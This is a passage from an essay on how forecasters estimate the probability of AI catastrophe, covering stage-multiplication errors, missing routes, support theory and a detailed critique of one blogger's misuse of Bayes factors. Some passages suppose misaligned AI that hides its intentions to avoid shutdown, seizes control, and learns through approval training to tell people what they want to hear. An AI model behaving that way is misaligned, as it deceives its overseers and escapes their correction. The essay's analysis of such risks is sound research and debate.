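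*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) presents this kind of under-adjustment as the main reason staged estimates come out too low. For example, a person who expects technologies to improve in sudden jumps will probably think both that AI is harder to align and that a misaligned AI could take over more easily. In a small calculation using estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages were positive, so reviewers who gave a high number at one stage tended to give high numbers at others. The post advises readers to put almost no trust in this result, though it is what one would expect if each reviewer had a general outlook that influenced every answer.

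One commenter tried to show that anybody who multiplies probabilities for six stages almost certainly underestimates the risk. The commenter supposed that the chance of avoiding an underestimate falls from 90% at the first stage to 50% at the sixth, and multiplied the six chances to get an 8% chance of avoiding one at every stage. This calculation also multiplies six guesses, so it has the same weakness as the estimates the commenter was criticising.

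Conditioning properly on a long list of stages may be too hard for anyone. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point about Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which had around 30 stages. If the early stages went well, one likely explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful. This would make it more likely that someone eventually develops the technology for revival, and would change most of the other later probabilities. Kaufman agreed that such adjustments are hard and counted this as a reason to take his kind of prediction less seriously.

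Dependence between stages can also lower the total. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments would be much more alarmed, and that should lower the chance that the damage becomes permanent. To find a stage that needs attention, the forecaster can ask whether they would write a different number if the previous stage had gone the other way. If not, either the stages are unrelated or the number isn't conditional on the previous stage. Where one underlying fact drives several stages, it is easier to estimate the whole chain once with the fact true and once with it false, then average the results, as in the example.

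### Missing routes

If the multiplied probability covers only one route to catastrophe, it is a lower bound on the total. Carlsmith accepted that his own product missed some routes, even though he was estimating only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

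A simple way to correct for missing routes is to estimate the share of all catastrophes that the listed route covers:

total probability = probability of the listed route / share of catastrophes that follow that route

When Bensinger challenged him, Carlsmith said he did not think scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%. Soares gave extra weight to accidental deployment and to a broad category of strange and surprising exceptions to Carlsmith's conditions.

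*Multiple stages of fallacy* plays down this problem because most of the 32 true-or-false combinations of five premises cannot easily end in an AI takeover. This is a fair point about Carlsmith's argument, since almost any takeover requires the later premises to be true. It is less reassuring for existential catastrophe from AI in general, which a dictator or a terrorist with an obedient AI could cause without any of the stages that involve misalignment.

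An estimator can test the list of claims by trying to describe a catastrophe in which one of them is false. If that is easy, the list needs another route to catastrophe. But adding routes can inflate the total, just as adding stages can shrink it. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but the chance that at least one happens is about 40% if they are independent, and only 5% if they are ten descriptions of the same future. Someone reluctant to write any number below 5% can make almost anything look likely by adding more routes.

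### How the list is written

People with the same knowledge give different estimates for the same event depending on which possibilities they see written down. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using the reasons a car might fail to start. They showed some participants a diagram with six named causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition system, and a seventh branch for all other problems. These participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause, and on average attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

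Another group saw a version without three of the named causes: the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so that category should have risen to 46.8%, the sum of what the first group had given it and the three missing causes. It rose only to 14%. Experienced car mechanics did only a little better, giving the enlarged category about 22% when it should have received about 44%.

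Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory of such results, called support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not directly to events. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence it brings to mind. A person's judged probability for A as opposed to B is then:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting A into A₁ and A₂ usually brings more to mind, so s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂). In one study, students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Other students gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%.

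In a P(doom) estimate, the side with the more detailed list therefore tends to gain probability. People will probably give "AI kills everyone somehow" a lower number than the sum of their separate estimates for engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and a slow loss of control over the economy. "Humanity muddles through" will likewise probably get less than a list of treaties, technical fixes and early warnings. Kaufman had a related problem in his first cryonics estimate, which included so many separate "other" categories that the chance of failure for unspecified reasons came to 75%. He later removed most of it.

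*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes a similar bias in how Carlsmith's report frames its stages. The report is framed around whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but it could instead be framed around whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thought the first framing might lower everyone's estimates of the risk. Reaching lasting safety may also take several steps, and multiplying their probabilities would give a low chance of survival.

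These biases show up when the probabilities of an exhaustive set of outcomes don't add up to 100%, or when a vague category gets a much lower probability than its members would get if named separately. The forecaster can describe survival and catastrophe in about the same detail, assign a probability to "something else" on each side, and adjust all the probabilities until they add up to 100%. This keeps the number of scenarios listed from determining the estimate, though it doesn't reveal the true probabilities.

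### Uncertainty about each input

The probability of each premise is itself uncertain. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40% (in the forum discussion he put the lower end at 0.1%). His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. This much uncertainty can seem like a reason to change the estimate itself, and there is a well-developed argument for changing it by a lot.

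In 2022 a health economist entered an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked them for a probability at each stage of a model based on Carlsmith's. He then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each stage from the range of answers and multiplied the values. Each run represented a possible world, and more than half of these worlds had a risk below 3%. His headline estimate was a 1.6% chance that, if someone builds AGI, it gets out of control and causes a catastrophe.

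The headline number was far below the respondents' own estimates. Their direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the products of their stage probabilities, and both were between 10% and 50%, so the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't explain the small headline number. It was small because the essay summarised the simulated worlds with a geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so a few very small numbers lower it a lot.

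The three safeguards from earlier show the difference. Suppose again that each safeguard's chance of failing is either 10% or 90%, and that both are equally plausible, but this time the three are unrelated. There are eight equally likely worlds:

| Safeguards with a 90% chance of failing | Number of worlds | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
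| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The eight risks have a geometric mean of 2.7% and an arithmetic mean of 12.5%. Half the worlds have a risk below 1%.

For someone who has to act without knowing which world they are in, 12.5% is the right number. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if all three safeguards fail. If the whole situation were repeated many times, with a new world chosen each time, the ticket would pay out one time in eight, so a fair price is $12.50. Anyone who used the geometric mean to price tickets at $2.70 would lose an average of nearly $10 on each one sold. An all-things-considered estimate is a probability to bet on, so it has to be the arithmetic mean over possible worlds.

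Multiplying a person's average probabilities for each stage, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, gives the same mean, as long as their uncertainties about the stages are unrelated. In that case, simulating the spread doesn't change the betting number. If the uncertainties are related, the number changes, usually upwards. When one underlying fact makes all three safeguards weak or all three strong, the chance that they all fail is 36.5%, as before, but the geometric mean is still 2.7%.

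The essay's simulation has the same limitation if it draws each stage's estimate separately, because it can then combine one respondent's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next. Carlsmith noticed this when he tried sampling from ranges for his own premises. The sampling narrowed the spread of his totals a little but missed some of the correlations.

The spread of outcomes is still worth knowing. In the eight-world example, most of the 12.5% comes from a single world where every safeguard is weak, so an easy way to find out whether we live in that world would be very valuable. The essay made the same point in advice that doesn't depend on the 1.6%. It recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether the real risk is high or low, starting with whether people could stop an AI that already had access to substantial resources.

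### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent exchange involves most of these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had failed.

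| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

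Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate contained all three of Yudkowsky's mistakes. The blogger had anticipated this charge, saying he had conditioned on each failure and that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who survives the first three stages will very probably survive the rest, whereas alignment could still succeed after ordinary training had failed. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious errors, but he didn't think intending to condition was enough.

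His main evidence was a remark in the review that an outside view of each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms objected that someone reasoning far into a chain of imagined events can't rely on general caution at each step. To show why, he supposed that humanity had a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 1% yearly risk looks small, but over the century it compounds to a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The example also shows that carelessly dividing a scenario into stages can make doom look likely as easily as unlikely.

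If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, and better methods are less likely to succeed. Suppose their chance of success falls from 70% to 40%. Suppose also that an AI that has defeated both kinds of method is better at hiding its intentions, so the chance of a shutdown falls from 60% to 40%. With these illustrative figures, conditioning would triple the total, from 2.6% to 7.8%.

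Harms also listed routes that the stages leave out. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, one rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, and people could lose control gradually by having to compete with machines. The blogger had given a separate figure of about 8% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. If that doesn't overlap with his 2.6%, his total for AI is about 10.6%, so quoting 2.6% as the total understates his view by a factor of four.

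Even so, fixing structural errors cannot bring the blogger's estimate close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. His first two stages limit the chance of a misalignment catastrophe to 27%, whatever happens at the other three. The main disagreement is over the 70% he gives ordinary training, which largely means rewarding an AI for behaviour that people approve of. The blogger argued that this has produced friendly systems so far. Harms replied that several chatbots have behaved badly, that the rest may seem friendly only because they are too weak to do serious harm, and that training on approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear. In conversation the blogger partly conceded the point, saying that current systems were not so much "nice" as not agentic. Lowering the 70% to 20%, along with the two illustrative changes above, would raise his total to about 21%.

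## Turning a consideration into a Bayes factor

Even a well-built inside view leaves out some relevant evidence. In June 2025 Robins lowered his estimate because of failed predictions of doom, superforecasters' low numbers and the apparent calm of insiders in AI companies and government. These are reasons to suspect that the probability calculated from the chain of claims is too high, but they don't belong in the chain because none of them is a step towards catastrophe. Bayes' theorem can turn such evidence into an adjustment, but only if the forecaster can estimate how likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming and how likely it would be if not.

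### The procedure

The inside-view estimate serves as the prior, and each consideration becomes a piece of evidence:

1. Convert the inside-view probability to odds.
2. State the evidence as a specific observation that could have turned out differently.
3. Estimate the probability of that observation if doom is coming.
4. Estimate the probability of the same observation if doom is not coming.
5. Divide the probability given doom by the probability given no doom. The result is the Bayes factor.
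6. Multiply the odds by the Bayes factor, then convert the new odds back to a probability.

Suppose a forecaster observes that in June 2025 most heads of leading AI companies were building more capable systems as fast as they could and rarely mentioned existential risk. The forecaster might imagine 100 worlds in which AI later causes a catastrophe and 100 in which it doesn't, and judge that the company heads would have behaved this way in 48 of the first group and 80 of the second. With these illustrative numbers, the Bayes factor is 0.48 / 0.80, or 0.6. An inside view of 30.63% is odds of 0.442. Multiplying those odds by 0.6 gives 0.265, which is a probability of 20.9%.

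The 48% and the 80% don't have to add up to 100%, because they are probabilities of the same observation in two different kinds of world. Neither is the probability of doom given that the company heads are calm, which is what the forecaster is trying to work out. Estimating that probability directly skips the procedure.

The Bayes factor depends on both estimates. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) supposes that one patient in five is ill and that a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The Bayes factor for a positive result is 3, which raises the probability of illness from 20% to 43%. The test in the earlier example also caught 90% of cases, but its factor was 9 because it gave fewer false alarms. Someone who considered only how often ill patients test positive would think the two tests were equally good.

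Vague evidence makes the estimates impossible. "Superforecasters think we'll probably be fine" could describe many different findings. Robins relied on an average probability of 0.12% among participants whom a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study classed as AI sceptics. A commenter on Robins's *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) objected that the study had deliberately sought sceptical forecasters. If that is right, a low average from this group was almost certain whether or not doom is coming, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. The same average from randomly chosen superforecasters could be much stronger evidence.

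The hypothesis needs the same care, because "doom" usually covers several kinds of future. About two-fifths of Robins's original 30.63% seems to have come from futures in which no AI seizes control, such as a permanent dictatorship. Insiders watching for a rebellious AI would see nothing alarming before such a future. Suppose that insiders would seem calm in 40% of the futures that end in an AI takeover and in 80% of all others. The Bayes factor for a takeover is then 40% / 80%, or 0.5. For doom as a whole, the probability that insiders seem calm is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%, or 56%, so the factor is 56% / 80%, or 0.7. A forecaster who chooses the factor with one kind of catastrophe in mind and then applies it to a total that includes other kinds will lower the total too much.

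### Robins's three factors

Robins did not estimate two probabilities for each consideration. He gave each one a single number, which he called a Bayes factor.

| Consideration | Factor | His reason for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have failed | 0.75 | It favours survival, but is too broad to justify a large change |
| Superforecasters put the risk very low | 0.2 | Either he or they must be wrong, and it is probably him |
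| AI developers and top officials seem calm | 0.6 | Developers are much more likely to believe their work is safe if it really is |

The three factors multiply to 0.09. As a Bayes factor, this means that the evidence as a whole is about 11 times as likely if humanity survives as it is if humanity is doomed. (Multiplying them is valid only if each factor allows for the evidence already counted. Superforecasters may be calm partly because insiders are.)

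He then made a mistake in step 6. He multiplied his inside-view probability by the factors, when he should have multiplied the odds.

| | Robins's calculation | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside view | 30.63% | 0.442 | 30.63% |
| After failed predictions (0.75) | 22.97% | 0.331 | 24.9% |
| After superforecasters (0.2) | 4.59% | 0.066 | 6.2% |
| After calm insiders (0.6) | 2.76% | 0.040 | 3.8% |

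Later that month he raised his inside view to 37.5%, kept the same factors, and got 3.38%. The correct calculation starts from odds of 0.6, which the factors reduce to 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%.

A gap of one or two percentage points is easy to miss when every number is a guess. No one mentions it in the 11 comments on the forum copy of his post.

### Why the mistake matters

Multiplying the wrong quantity does little damage to a low inside view, but the damage grows as the inside view rises. Here is the same factor of 0.09 applied to several starting points:

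| Inside view | Multiplying the probability | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 30.63% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 21.3% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| 99% | 8.9% | 89.9% |

Multiplying the probability by 0.09 caps the final estimate at 9%, however strong the arguments about AI are, since even a 100% probability of doom would become 9%.

Odds have no upper limit. A person at 99% thinks doom is 99 times as likely as survival. Evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11 reduces this to about 9 times, or 90%. To get from 99% down to 8.9%, the person would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Robins did not claim evidence anywhere near that strong.

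In a comment on *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, a forum user called Jason said that the factors largely determined the outcome and limited it to between 0% and 9%. He wanted Robins to say this at the top, so that readers would know how little the headline number depended on the Doom Train. Jason described the published calculation fairly, but he did not identify why it had a 9% ceiling. The ceiling came from multiplying probabilities, not from the evidence. Applying the same three factors to the odds would allow any result from 0% to 100%, depending on the inside view.

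All three of Robins's factors were below 1. A factor above 1 would have exposed the mistake, as with the positive medical test. Multiplying the probability of 30.63% by 4 gives an impossible 122.5%, while multiplying the odds by 4 gives a probability of 64%.

Running any calculation of this kind for the opposite hypothesis is a way to test it. If the evidence multiplies the odds of doom by 0.09, it must multiply the odds of survival by 1 / 0.09, or about 11.1. Robins's inside view put the probability of survival at 69.37%, and multiplying that probability by 1 / 0.09 gives 771%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds of survival instead raises them from 2.26 to 25.2, a probability of 96.2%, which is consistent with a 3.8% chance of doom.

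The confusion is understandable because there really is a ratio that multiplies probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out both ratios:

probability ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence)

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)

Forecasters who work this way call the likelihood ratio a Bayes factor. The encyclopedia's example is a randomly chosen American in 2000, who had a 0.873% chance of dying that year. People aged 75 or over made up about 6% of the population, 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived. If we learn that the person was 75 or over, we can multiply the probability of death by 57% / 6%, or about 9.4, or the odds of death by 57% / 5.6%, or about 10.1. Both methods give an 8.2% probability of death.

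The two ratios are close in this example because few people died. They differ more when the event is likelier. Another drawback of the probability ratio is that it changes with the prior, because P(evidence) is an average over the worlds where the hypothesis is true and the worlds where it is false, weighted by how likely each kind is. The likelihood ratio doesn't include this average, and Joyce (2003) points out in *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* that it stays the same when only the prior changes. Two people with very different inside views can therefore use the same Bayes factor, but each would need their own probability ratio.

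Robins multiplied two different inside views by the same 0.09. Going from 30.63% to 2.76% requires a true Bayes factor of 0.064, and going from 37.5% to 3.38% requires one of 0.058. The three considerations therefore counted as slightly stronger evidence against doom after he became more worried about AI, although he had learned nothing new about them.

### The calculation as a weighted average

Robins's arithmetic is correct for a different method. Multiplying a probability p by a number k between 0 and 1 gives the same answer as a weighted average of p and zero:

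k × p = k × p + (1 − k) × 0

Read this way, a factor of 0.2 gives 20% of the weight to his model and 80% to a source that puts the chance of doom at zero. With all three factors, his model gets 9% of the weight and such sources get the other 91%.

There is some evidence that he was thinking along these lines. He argued for the 0.2 by saying that he and the superforecasters could not both be right and that he was probably the one who was wrong. This is a judgement about whom to trust, which leads naturally to an average. He replaced the three factors with an explicit average in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, where he recalled giving superforecasters a weight of 80% the year before. That matches the 0.2 only if the 0.2 was the weight on his own view. But he argued for the 0.6 by comparing how likely developers would be to feel safe in a safe world and in a dangerous one, which is how to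 argue for a Bayes factor. He seems to have combined the two methods without noticing that they require different arithmetic.

The calculation's ceiling is correct if we treat it as an average, because someone who gives 91% of the weight to sources with estimates of zero should never end up above 9%. The remaining question is whether those sources exist and whether their estimates are really zero.

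Treating the superforecasters' estimate as zero makes little difference. The weighted average of 30.63% and their actual estimate of 0.12% is 6.2%, compared with 6.1% if they had said zero. Zero is a much worse assumption for the insiders. Robins inferred from their behaviour, not from any estimates they had given, that they thought the risks insignificant, "or at least that such risks are manageable". But a person could call a 5% risk manageable. If the insiders' estimate was 5%, the last step of his calculation would be 0.6 × 4.59% + 0.4 × 5%, which gives 4.8% instead of 2.76%. The record of failed predictions is even harder to fit into an average, because it isn't anyone's estimate of the chance that AI dooms humanity.

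The two readings also respond differently to a change in the inside view. If Robins had raised his inside view from 30.63% to 60%, the average would have risen from 2.8% to 5.4%, and the Bayesian answer from 3.8% to 11.9%. Anyone who publishes a discount should therefore say which method they used, even if both give similar answers for their own starting point.

### How the factors changed in debate

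Robins defended the three factors in the recorded debate that Shapira published on 15 July 2025. Shapira correctly stated the rule for multiplying odds, and Robins agreed, saying he would multiply whatever odds he had by 0.75. Neither noticed that Robins's published calculation had multiplied a probability rather than odds.

Shapira then applied the two-worlds test to the record of failed predictions. He asked what people would see before 2027 if humanity were going to die out that year, and what they would see if it were going to last much longer. In both cases, they would see that humanity had never gone extinct. Robins conceded that he had probably been wrong to call this consideration a Bayes factor, but he still wanted to count it somewhere and suggested weakening it to 0.8 or 0.85.

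On the superforecasters, Shapira mentioned a well-regarded forecasting group that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 32%, and said he had heard that many of the very low estimates came from before ChatGPT. Robins had not seen the group's estimate and wanted to read it first. On the insiders, Shapira read out endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from former national security officials. Robins replied that maybe he should weaken this factor too, "to I don't know, 0.4 or something". But that factor was already 0.6, so lowering it to 0.4 would have strengthened the case against doom. He may have been thinking of the superforecaster factor, which ended up at 0.4.

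| Consideration | June 2025 | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have failed | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters put the risk very low | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AI developers and top officials seem calm | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Product** | **0.09** | **0.224** |
| **Result, multiplying the probability** | **3.4%** | **8.4%** |
| **Result, multiplying the odds** | **5.1%** | **11.8%** |

Robins announced a change from 3% to 8%. Most of it came from doubling the superforecaster factor. The inside view stayed at 37.5%, though he and Shapira rounded it to 38%. The new factors also raised the ceiling from 9% to 22.4%, still less than half of Shapira's estimate of about 50%.

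Shapira was right that odds show how large this revision was, but he overstated its size. Moving from 3% to 8% multiplies the odds by 2.8. He compared this to moving from 50% to more than 90%, but the same factor would take someone from 50% to only about 74%.

He had two broader objections. One was that Robins had picked three considerations out of many, and that the two of them could probably think of others that would "multiply you back up", such as the mass extinctions in Earth's history. Robins replied that these might bear on the chance of human extinction over the next thousand years but were weak evidence about one particular cause in the next twenty. That reply was reasonable, but it didn't address the selection problem, which is that a forecaster who lists only reasons to doubt the inside view will always end up below it.

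Shapira also objected to having a separate category of Bayes factors, arguing that every consideration should be a stop on the Doom Train. Robins answered that someone who was 99% sure vaccines are dangerous should drop to below 10% on learning that experts overwhelmingly consider them safe. This is a good reason to have some way of adjusting an inside view from outside, but the adjustment requires very strong evidence. Going from 99% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 1/900, so the expert consensus would have to be about 900 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous. That could well be true of vaccines, which researchers have tested on very large numbers of people. Robins admitted that the comparison with AI was imperfect, and his own factors for AI had a combined strength of only 11.

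When Shapira pressed him on how much he trusted the result, Robins gave a 95% range from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%. As long as he kept the three factors, his method could not have produced a number near the top of that range, whatever he believed about AI. A range that wide makes sense only if he also doubted the factors.

### What a factor chosen by feel lacks

Correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed Robins's estimate. His original factors would have reduced his August 2026 inside view of 42.22% to 3.8% if he multiplied the probability, or to 6.2% if he multiplied the odds. Both are far below the 17.42% he settled on after rejecting the factors. When he retracted the discounts, he discussed his reasons for them but not the arithmetic.

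The more serious gap was in steps 3 and 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayes' theorem is useful partly because people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts the evidence. The hypothesis may logically entail the evidence, or they may know the evidence's frequency or objective probability when the hypothesis is true. Scientists often design experiments to meet one of these conditions. Any remaining dispute about the result then comes down to their priors.

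Nobody knows these things about AI doom, so the two probabilities will also be judgements. Writing them down still helps, because other people can then question each one. A factor of 0.2 for the superforecasters' estimates could reflect many different beliefs. One person might think superforecasters had a 90% chance of giving such low estimates if humanity is safe and an 18% chance if it is doomed. Another might put those chances at 10% and 2%. Both get a factor of 0.2, but the first would need evidence that forecasters would nearly always recognise a safe world, and the second would need evidence that such low estimates would be surprising in any world.

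With only Robins's factor of 0.2 to go on, a critic can say little more than that it seems too low. If Robins had published the 90% and the 18%, the critic could have accepted the 90% and disputed the 18%, arguing that superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened in the past. Since AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, they might give a low estimate even in a doomed world, perhaps 70% of the time. The factor would then be 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. With Robins's other factors unchanged, his original inside view of 30.63% would fall to 13.4% instead of 3.8%. He and the critic would also know exactly what they disagreed about, and could check how superforecasters had done on earlier unprecedented events.

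Factors chosen by feel are also easy to fit to a conclusion. Robins said in his post that he had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before he began. He admitted that 2.76%, near the middle of that range, might look like confirmation bias, but promised that he had not been trying to reach it. Jason suspected that Robins might have chosen larger or smaller factors if the Doom Train had given a different total. In the debate, Shapira asked Robins to set the calculation aside and give his intuitive estimate, which was 3%. Robins explained that he had already been weighing the same three considerations informally, so the factors described where his intuition came from. That may be true, but the published numbers fit Jason's explanation equally well. After the debate had raised the calculated figure to 8%, Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5%.

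A forecaster can guard against this by estimating the two probabilities for every consideration before working out the inside-view total, and by looking for considerations on both sides. It also helps to write down how the opposite observation would have changed the estimate, because if calm insiders are evidence against doom, worried insiders must be evidence for it. In the illustrative example, insiders seem calm in 48% of doomed worlds and 80% of safe ones, so they seem worried in 52% and 20%, which gives a factor of 2.6. A forecaster who would not multiply the odds of doom by 2.6 if insiders seemed worried should not multiply them by 0.6 because insiders seem calm.

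## Testing two common factors: failed predictions and calm insiders

Two considerations behind Robins's 2025 discount often come up in arguments about AI risk. One is that people have always predicted doom and always been wrong. The other is that the people closest to the technology don't seem frightened. Robins assigned these considerations factors of 0.75 and 0.6, respectively, and had dropped both by August 2026. We can test each factor by asking what its two underlying probabilities could reasonably be.

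### Humanity's record of survival

"Past predictions of doom have failed" combines two observations, that humanity has never gone extinct and that many people who expected a catastrophe were mistaken. Shapira's two-worlds objection in the debate concerned the first. That observation has a factor of about 1 because humanity would have survived until now whether or not doom was near. Shapira also compared the argument to that of a prisoner who will hang tomorrow and should take no comfort from having woken up alive every day so far. Robins conceded the point but kept a weakened factor of 0.8.

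A factor slightly below 1 can be justified. In June 2025 Robins took the record as a sign that humanity is good at avoiding dangers and innovating its way out of trouble, and the same ability might help with AI. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be resilient or fragile. If it is resilient, it had a 99% chance of surviving the dangers of the past century and now has a 20% chance of AI doom. If it is fragile, those chances are 80% and 40%. Survival so far then has a probability of 86% if AI doom is coming and 91% if it isn't, which gives a factor of 0.95. A factor of 0.75 would require a fragile humanity to have had only a 27% chance of surviving the past century, and few people who want to be reassured by history believe it was that dangerous.

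### Failed predictions as a class

A better defence of the factor concerns the people who make the predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) accepts that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning and deserves a separate assessment. But it suggests that the predictions may share a common pattern, however plausible any one scenario is, because people have expected technology to destroy civilisation so many times and the ideas have spread in such similar ways.

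If that is right, a convincing argument for doom is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader believes that the case for a real catastrophe would convince them 90% of the time and the case for an imaginary one 10% of the time. Being convinced then has a Bayes factor of 9. After studying the history of failed predictions, the reader raises the figure for imaginary catastrophes from 10% to 30%. The factor falls to 3, so the reader's odds of doom should fall to a third of what they were.

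That is a much bigger discount than Robins's 0.75, but it has two limits. First, it applies only if the reader learns that false predictions convince careful people. A long list of prophecies that would never have convinced them doesn't change the 10%. Second, if imaginary catastrophes turn out to be just as persuasive as real ones, the factor is 1, which returns the reader to whatever they believed before hearing the argument. The failure of other people's arguments can cancel the support that an argument seemed to give, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

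On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to work out what people mean when they answer warnings about AI with a story about an old panic over coffee. They might be showing that a warning can be wrong, but he thought this proved little. Or they might want to remind listeners of all the other moral panics they have heard about. In that case the argument depends on which panics the listeners remember, and those are probably the ones that now look silly.

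In October 2025, algon33's *The Doomers Were Right* listed the usual examples of doomsayers' predictions: television would destroy people's ability to read, coffee shops would destroy the social order, machines would put textile workers out of work, and books would harm people's memories. As its title indicates, the essay sides with the doomsayers. One reader replied that anyone who wants to rebut the claim that doomsayers are always wrong has to collect unbiased data. Anyone who makes that claim needs unbiased data too. None of the four predictions was about the end of humanity, so even if all of them had failed, that would be weak evidence about predictions that are.

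### Which predictions to count

The size of the discount depends on the reference class. In August 2026 Robins argued that he had used the wrong one. He wrote that most prophecies of the end of the world came from grifters, religious zealots and cranks who knew little about the relevant science, whereas Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers have warned about AI. He thought the right class was warnings by leading experts that innovations in their own field might cause human extinction. Besides AI, he could think of only one example, nuclear weapons.

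Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of which cases to count can matter. If every possible rate of catastrophe seemed equally likely at the start, then after n warnings and no catastrophes, the chance that the next warning comes true is 1 / (n + 2). Counting 200 failed prophecies gives 0.5%, while counting one failed warning gives 33%. Neither is a serious estimate of the risk from AI, since the difference comes entirely from that choice.

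Robins's class is also less clearly defined than he suggested. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) discussed fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth, or set off a change in empty space that would destroy the observable universe. The fears led to a detailed technical report, and the collider has since run for years without harm. Whether this case belongs in the class depends on whether investigating a possibility counts as warning about it.

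The nuclear case is also weak evidence against experts. An expert who says a technology might cause extinction isn't proved wrong when it doesn't. Suppose one physicist in 1950 put the chance of nuclear extinction by now at 10% and another put it at zero. Our survival was 90% likely on the first view and certain on the second, so it lowers the odds that the first physicist was right rather than the second by only a tenth. Prophets who were certain the world would end on a particular date are much easier to refute.

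Some people would put AI in the broader class because of how the warnings sound. Ryan Briggs, whose post prompted Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, argued that claims about AI risk closely match messianic prophecies in modern, secular form, which he called an exceptional coincidence at the very least. But he also thought people had underrated a reader's suggestion that the danger might be real but so strange that people fall back on familiar stories to describe it. If people would tell the story this way whether or not the danger was real, the resemblance is weak evidence about whether it is.

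The reference class should instead be based on what makes a warning reliable, such as knowledge of the mechanism and a chance to test the reasoning on smaller cases. AI researchers do better on both counts than religious prophets but worse than nuclear physicists, who could measure the effects of a bomb, whereas nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. A sensible forecaster would therefore lower their estimate somewhat in light of past failed predictions if their inside view relied on the kind of argument that has misled careful people before. The number of failed prophecies alone doesn't determine how much to lower it.

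### The anthropic shadow

Robins's second reason for dropping the factor was that nobody would be here to notice if humanity had gone extinct earlier, so he thought it was wrong to draw any comfort from the lack of past extinctions. The blogger at Cold Button Issues had used the same argument to defend failed prophets, suggesting that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting doom.

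In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own past, because no observers would have existed afterwards. They and others have claimed that people underestimate risk because these catastrophes are missing from their past. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, thought that people could not infer from Earth's long history that cosmic catastrophes are rare, because any observer must find that their own species has survived so far.

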